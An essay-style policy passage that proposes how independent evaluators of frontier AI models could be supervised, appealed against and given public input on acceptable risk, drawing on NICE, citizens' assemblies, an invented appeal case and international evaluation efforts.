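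Governments can also check one another. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio. An evaluator that the US government had excluded could still publish from Helsinki or Ottawa if it had access to the model. US states can provide the same check, unless Congress stops them. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the FRONTIER Act, praised it in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office for avoiding "a fifty-state patchwork". Developers have good reason to want one set of rules, since fifty different tests would waste a lot of time. But if only the federal government could license evaluators, one administration could silence the licensed evaluators in every state. Congress could avoid this by setting a single national test and letting states license the evaluators who carry it out.

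## Appeals and the public's say in acceptable risk

Even a well-supervised evaluator will sometimes reach a verdict that other people think is wrong. A developer may be unable to launch a model because the evaluator overstated a danger, or people who have never used the model may get hurt because the evaluator missed one. Both groups have better reason to accept the outcome if they can contest it and if somebody who answers to the public decided how much risk was acceptable.

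### Why people accept decisions they disagree with

Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about how the European Union can justify its power. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in decisions, usually through representatives they elected, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials make decisions. It covers whether they are competent and open, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they listen to those affected.

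AI evaluators can't rely much on results, because nobody can yet show that their estimates of catastrophic risk are right. Most of them can't rely on participation either, since neither voters nor legislators chose them, and if Estlund is right, their expertise doesn't make up for that. Designers can improve a scheme's procedure fairly quickly, but Schmidt argues that a fair procedure can't make up for a lack of good results or participation, although those two can partly make up for each other. An unfair procedure does a lot of damage, because people who see bias or incompetence start to doubt everything else.

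Steffek (2019) is more critical in *The limits of proceduralism*, seeing the popularity of Schmidt's idea as part of a general drift towards judging institutions by their procedures. A right of appeal is still worth having, but the public also needs a say in how much risk to accept.

### The precedent of NICE

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has struggled with all three sources of legitimacy since 1999. It decides whether the National Health Service in England should pay for new medicines. Its committees estimate what a medicine costs for each quality-adjusted life year it provides (a year in full health or the equivalent). For many years NICE's usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise it to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal with the United States on medicine prices. Critics could object that ministers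 had given way to a trading partner, but they knew that ministers were responsible for the decision.

NICE also published its moral assumptions. *Social Value Judgements*, issued in 2005 and revised in 2008, included a rule that patients' age should not count against them unless it affects how much a treatment would help or harm them. In 2020 NICE replaced it with a new statement of principles. Victoria Charlton compared the two in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence* (2022) and concluded that the new version explains how NICE makes decisions but gives little of the grounds for them.

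From 2002 NICE had a Citizens Council of 30 people, recruited to resemble the population, who met for a few days at a time to discuss moral questions. They did not judge individual medicines. NICE took their advice on age. Most members also wanted NICE to allow, in exceptional cases, for the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in danger whatever the cost. NICE declined because money spent that way could deprive other patients of care.

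Celia Davies, Margaret Wetherell and Elizabeth Barnett followed the Council's early meetings for *Citizens at the Centre* (2006). Members struggled to deliberate at first, and the researchers had trouble tracing any effect on NICE's decisions. The Council stopped meeting in the mid-2010s, and NICE later started NICE Listens, a programme of occasional public discussions. The Council seems to have influenced general principles more than particular cases. An AI agency that set up a similar council should have to answer each of its recommendations in writing, so that outsiders could at least see which ones the agency rejected.

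NICE's appeals have had clearer effects. Companies, patient groups and professional bodies can appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion from the evidence. A panel of people who took no part in the original decision hears the case, and NICE normally waits for the result before publishing final guidance. If the panel upholds the appeal, it can't approve the medicine itself and usually sends the matter back to the committee.

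The losing side can also go to court. In 2008 the drug company Eisai persuaded the Court of Appeal that NICE had treated it unfairly over an Alzheimer's medicine. NICE had given Eisai a read-only copy of the spreadsheet behind its decision, so the company couldn't change the assumptions to see how they affected the result. An AI developer would have a similar complaint if neither it nor anyone it trusted could rerun an evaluator's test.

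### Designing an appeal

A scheme needs an appeals panel only if an evaluator's report has consequences the developer can't ignore, such as a legal duty to delay a release.

The developer has the most obvious reason to appeal, but another evaluator may also know that a test was too easy or too hard. People whom the model might harm also need a way to challenge a favourable report, because if only developers could appeal, evaluators would learn that nobody challenges lenient reports. Almost anybody could claim that a frontier model affects them, so the law could name organisations to act for the public, such as consumer groups and hospital associations. These organisations should have to point to a specific error or new evidence.

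The grounds could be close to NICE's, with a separate one for mistakes of fact:

| Ground | Example | What the panel can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The evaluator scored a failed task as a success | Order an independent repeat of the disputed part |
| Method | The evaluator ignored the published rule for counting cheating | Order a new calculation |
| Procedure | A member of the team was negotiating for a job with a competitor | Order a fresh evaluation if the fault could have changed the result |
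| Excess of power | The evaluator demanded a ban because it thinks AI is advancing too fast | Strike out that part of the report |

An appeals panel of five might have a legally trained chair, two technical experts with no recent ties to either side, and two members from outside the field. The panel should check the evaluator's finding. An official who answers to elected representatives should decide whether the risk is worth taking, because an appointed panel has no better claim to make that decision than the evaluator has.

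NICE's appeals can delay a decision by months, which would be too slow for AI models that developers replace several times a year. An appellant could have five working days to file, and the panel another 15 to rule. These deadlines are realistic only if the panel already exists and its members know the tests.

The release should wait if a report finds a hazard above a threshold set in advance, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The wait should end automatically after about 30 days unless the panel or the agency gives written reasons for extending it. Otherwise, a slow panel could block a product without ever ruling against it. An appeal against a favourable report should not normally delay the release, because a company could then hold up a competitor by paying someone to appeal. The chair could make an exception if there is strong evidence of serious,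 irreversible harm.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a law covers models that complete more than 20% of 50 named tasks, each of which involves breaking into the computers of a water or power company. Developers must hold back such a model until an agency has approved its safeguards. The developer Ridgeway plans to release a model on 8 June. On 1 June the evaluator Tallis reports that the model completed 14 of the tasks, or 28%.

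Ridgeway appeals on 3 June. It says the test was flawed because the target computers in eight tasks still had the manufacturer's default password, which made them much easier to break into. The model completed six of those eight tasks. It completed 8 of the remaining 42, or 19%, just below the threshold.

The panel asks a second evaluator, Morrow, to review the eight tasks, and Morrow partly agrees with Ridgeway. Tallis had left the default password in place by accident in four of them, and on purpose in the other four to copy a mistake that real water plants sometimes make. The model completed three tasks in each group. If the panel removes only the four tasks with accidental passwords, the score is 11 of 46, or 24%. Morrow then runs the 46 tasks five times each, and the model succeeds in 51 of 230 attempts, or 22%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%.

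On 22 June the panel publishes its ruling. It upholds Ridgeway's complaint about four tasks and rejects it for the other four, because the law covers real systems. It finds that Tallis should have let Ridgeway comment on the set-up before reporting, but that the appeal has corrected this. It also removes a sentence in which Tallis wrote that nobody should ever release such a model, because that decision was not part of Tallis's task under the law. The panel reports a corrected result of 22%, which is still over the threshold, and states the uncertainty.

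The head of the agency now has to decide about safeguards. Tallis puts the chance of serious harm from an unrestricted release at 10%, and Morrow puts it at 4%. Ridgeway offers to block hacking requests and sell only to customers whose identity it has checked. With those safeguards, the estimates fall to 3% and 1%. Guidance approved by the legislature treats a wrongful release as 19 times as bad as a wrongful delay, so the agency should hold a model back if the chance of serious harm is above 5%.

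She allows the restricted release from 25 June because both estimates for it are below 5%. For an unrestricted release, one estimate is above 5% and the other is below, so she refuses it for 90 days while the evaluators work out why they disagree, since she can reconsider a delay but can't undo a release. Her published decision includes both sets of estimates, the ratio of 19 and her answer to Ridgeway's objections, but leaves out the details of the attacks.

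Ridgeway has lost 17 days and can go to court if it thinks she exceeded her powers. A hospital association considers even the restricted release reckless and tries to appeal, but the panel rejects the appeal because the association has no new evidence. The association actually objects to the ratio of 19, so it should raise that with the legislature.

### How the public could help set the threshold

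Elected legislators have the best claim to choose such a ratio, but they rarely debate numbers like this, and a general election can't settle one. Surveys give only general guidance. Roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models in a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. That is strong support for testing, but an agency can't use it to decide which test result should stop a release.

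A citizens' assembly could give legislators more specific advice. Organisers choose people by lot, adjust the group so that it resembles the population, and pay members to spend several weekends questioning witnesses and agreeing recommendations. The assembly needs to be fairly large to make it likely that small minorities are included. If organisers drew 30 people (the size of NICE's Council) purely at random, there would be a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of including nobody from a minority that makes up 5% of the population. With 100 people, the chance would be 0.6%.

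*Understanding Risk* (1996), a National Research Council report edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg, recommended combining expert analysis with public discussion. The Council's 1983 report had focused on keeping assessment distinct from decisions about what to do. The 1996 committee worried that experts could answer questions very well that did not matter to the people affected. It wanted those people to help frame the problem from the start, and wanted analysis and discussion to alternate so that each could correct the other.

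For AI, this could work as follows:

1. An assembly lists the harms it wants evaluators to study, which might include fraud as well as biological weapons.
2. Evaluators report what they can measure and how uncertain they are.
3. Members discuss specific trade-offs, such as whether to delay a useful model for three months to avoid a small chance of a week-long power cut.
4. Analysts work out which threshold the answers imply, and members say whether they accept it.
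5. The legislature or agency sets the threshold and explains any departure from the assembly's advice.

The fourth step uses the same arithmetic as the agency's decision about Ridgeway. If members would delay a model for a 5% chance of the power cut but not for a 2% chance, they are treating the power cut as between 19 and 49 times as bad as the delay. Some members may find that range absurd when they see it and change their answers.

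### Whether ordinary people can do this

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, reports on two British citizens' juries held in 2019. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. They compared accurate AI systems whose decisions nobody could explain with less accurate systems that gave explanations. Jurors generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but thought explanations mattered at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice. Experts who wanted one rule for every use of AI might have missed this sensible distinction.

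In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the most widely supported rules. In tests, it was about as capable as a model trained on the company's own rules and showed less social bias. But the participants voted online without questioning witnesses, so the exercise was closer to a survey than a citizens' assembly.

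There is much more evidence about public participation in environmental decisions. The National Research Council reviewed it in 2008 and concluded that participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions if agencies do it well, and can make matters worse if they do it badly.

Neither AI exercise required people to estimate a small chance of a catastrophe, which even experts find very hard. The evidence therefore supports asking lay panels which trade-offs they would accept and leaving evaluators to estimate the probabilities.

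### Delay, capture and secrecy

An assembly takes months to organise, so it could not consider every new model. It could instead recommend a threshold for each type of danger in advance, and meet again every two years or when evaluators discover something new.

Activists can't easily pack an assembly that organisers choose by lot, although people who accept the invitation may be unusually interested in AI. Activists or companies could more easily influence the witnesses and briefing papers, because most members start out knowing little about AI. A steering group that included both sceptics and people worried about AI could approve the papers. Organisers could also run two assemblies separately, with different facilitators and witnesses. If the two recommended very different thresholds, the legislature would have reason to suspect that the organisers had influenced the results.

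Officials may also ignore an assembly after making large promises to it. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals unfiltered, but his government dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members rated the government's response about 3 out of 10. Officials would do better to promise only a written answer to each recommendation, and then provide it.

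Some evidence about AI models has to stay secret. Assembly members can say how much risk they would accept without seeing the questions in a classified hacking test, but they need some assurance that the agency applied the threshold honestly. *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, by De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, tested how people react to openness, using fictional accounts of decisions in schools. Openness could make people more willing to accept how officials had reached a decision, but its effects were unpredictable. Officials who met in private could also gain acceptance by carefully justifying their decision afterwards. A school is very different from an AI agency, but the finding suggests that an agency with secret evidence should take great care over the reasons it publishes.

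### Whose public?

An assembly of Californians would leave out most of the people whom a Californian model could harm. Leaders of other countries tried to gain more influence in September 2026 with a joint statement led by Finland and Norway. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), and the number of countries later rose to nearly 30.

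The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) urges companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It says governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to "trusted evaluation". The leaders also want UN members to explore an international institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, but they do not propose a way to choose those thresholds.

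The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first signatories (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Matt O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has one of its own. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, was more hopeful and suggested that mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California's. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that the leaders have the wrong priority. He says a global agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on, whereas governments could enforce existing laws against them now.

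Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November, along with six other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). This would help small countries learn from tests they couldn't run themselves. But developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, and the complaint is right about that clause.

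Including more countries in evaluations does not necessarily give them much control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, such as computing power, funding and access to models. Using published documents, three researchers separately classified 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, then agreed on a classification for each. The paper then classifies the roles of ten government institutes in three international joint tests.

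In four of the African projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design, while Africans contributed at most things such as data, translations or test questions. In five, Africans led the design but either depended on other people's infrastructure or ran no models at all. In the other three, Africans led the design and had at least some control of the infrastructure. Only two projects, one in Uganda and one in South Africa, were highly independent. Expensive hardware was not always the obstacle. A Spanish study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single ordinary graphics card, yet its African co-authors received credit only for collecting images.

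The joint tests followed a similar pattern. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and led the analysis. Automated scores disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on which model did the scoring, and disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili therefore had little control over the scoring. There is no record that Canada's institute ran models in any of the joint tests either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain how the institutes divided the work.

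Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents can't show whether Kenya or Canada chose its role, and that a report may have left out some of the two countries' work. They also define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so it was bound to depend somewhat on infrastructure. More debatably, they count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period, but free computing from a technology company as only partly so. This helps the Ugandan project's rating, though a donor can still influence an evaluator that hopes for another grant.

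One proposal is that each country in a joint test should lead the work on at least one kind of harm, have direct access to the models for several years, and be free to publish separately. With a right of appeal as well, Kenya's institute could challenge a favourable report that relied on faulty Kiswahili scoring, and the panel could order a new test with human reviewers. The institute would need temporary access to the model to prove its case, so the law should grant that access along with the right to appeal.
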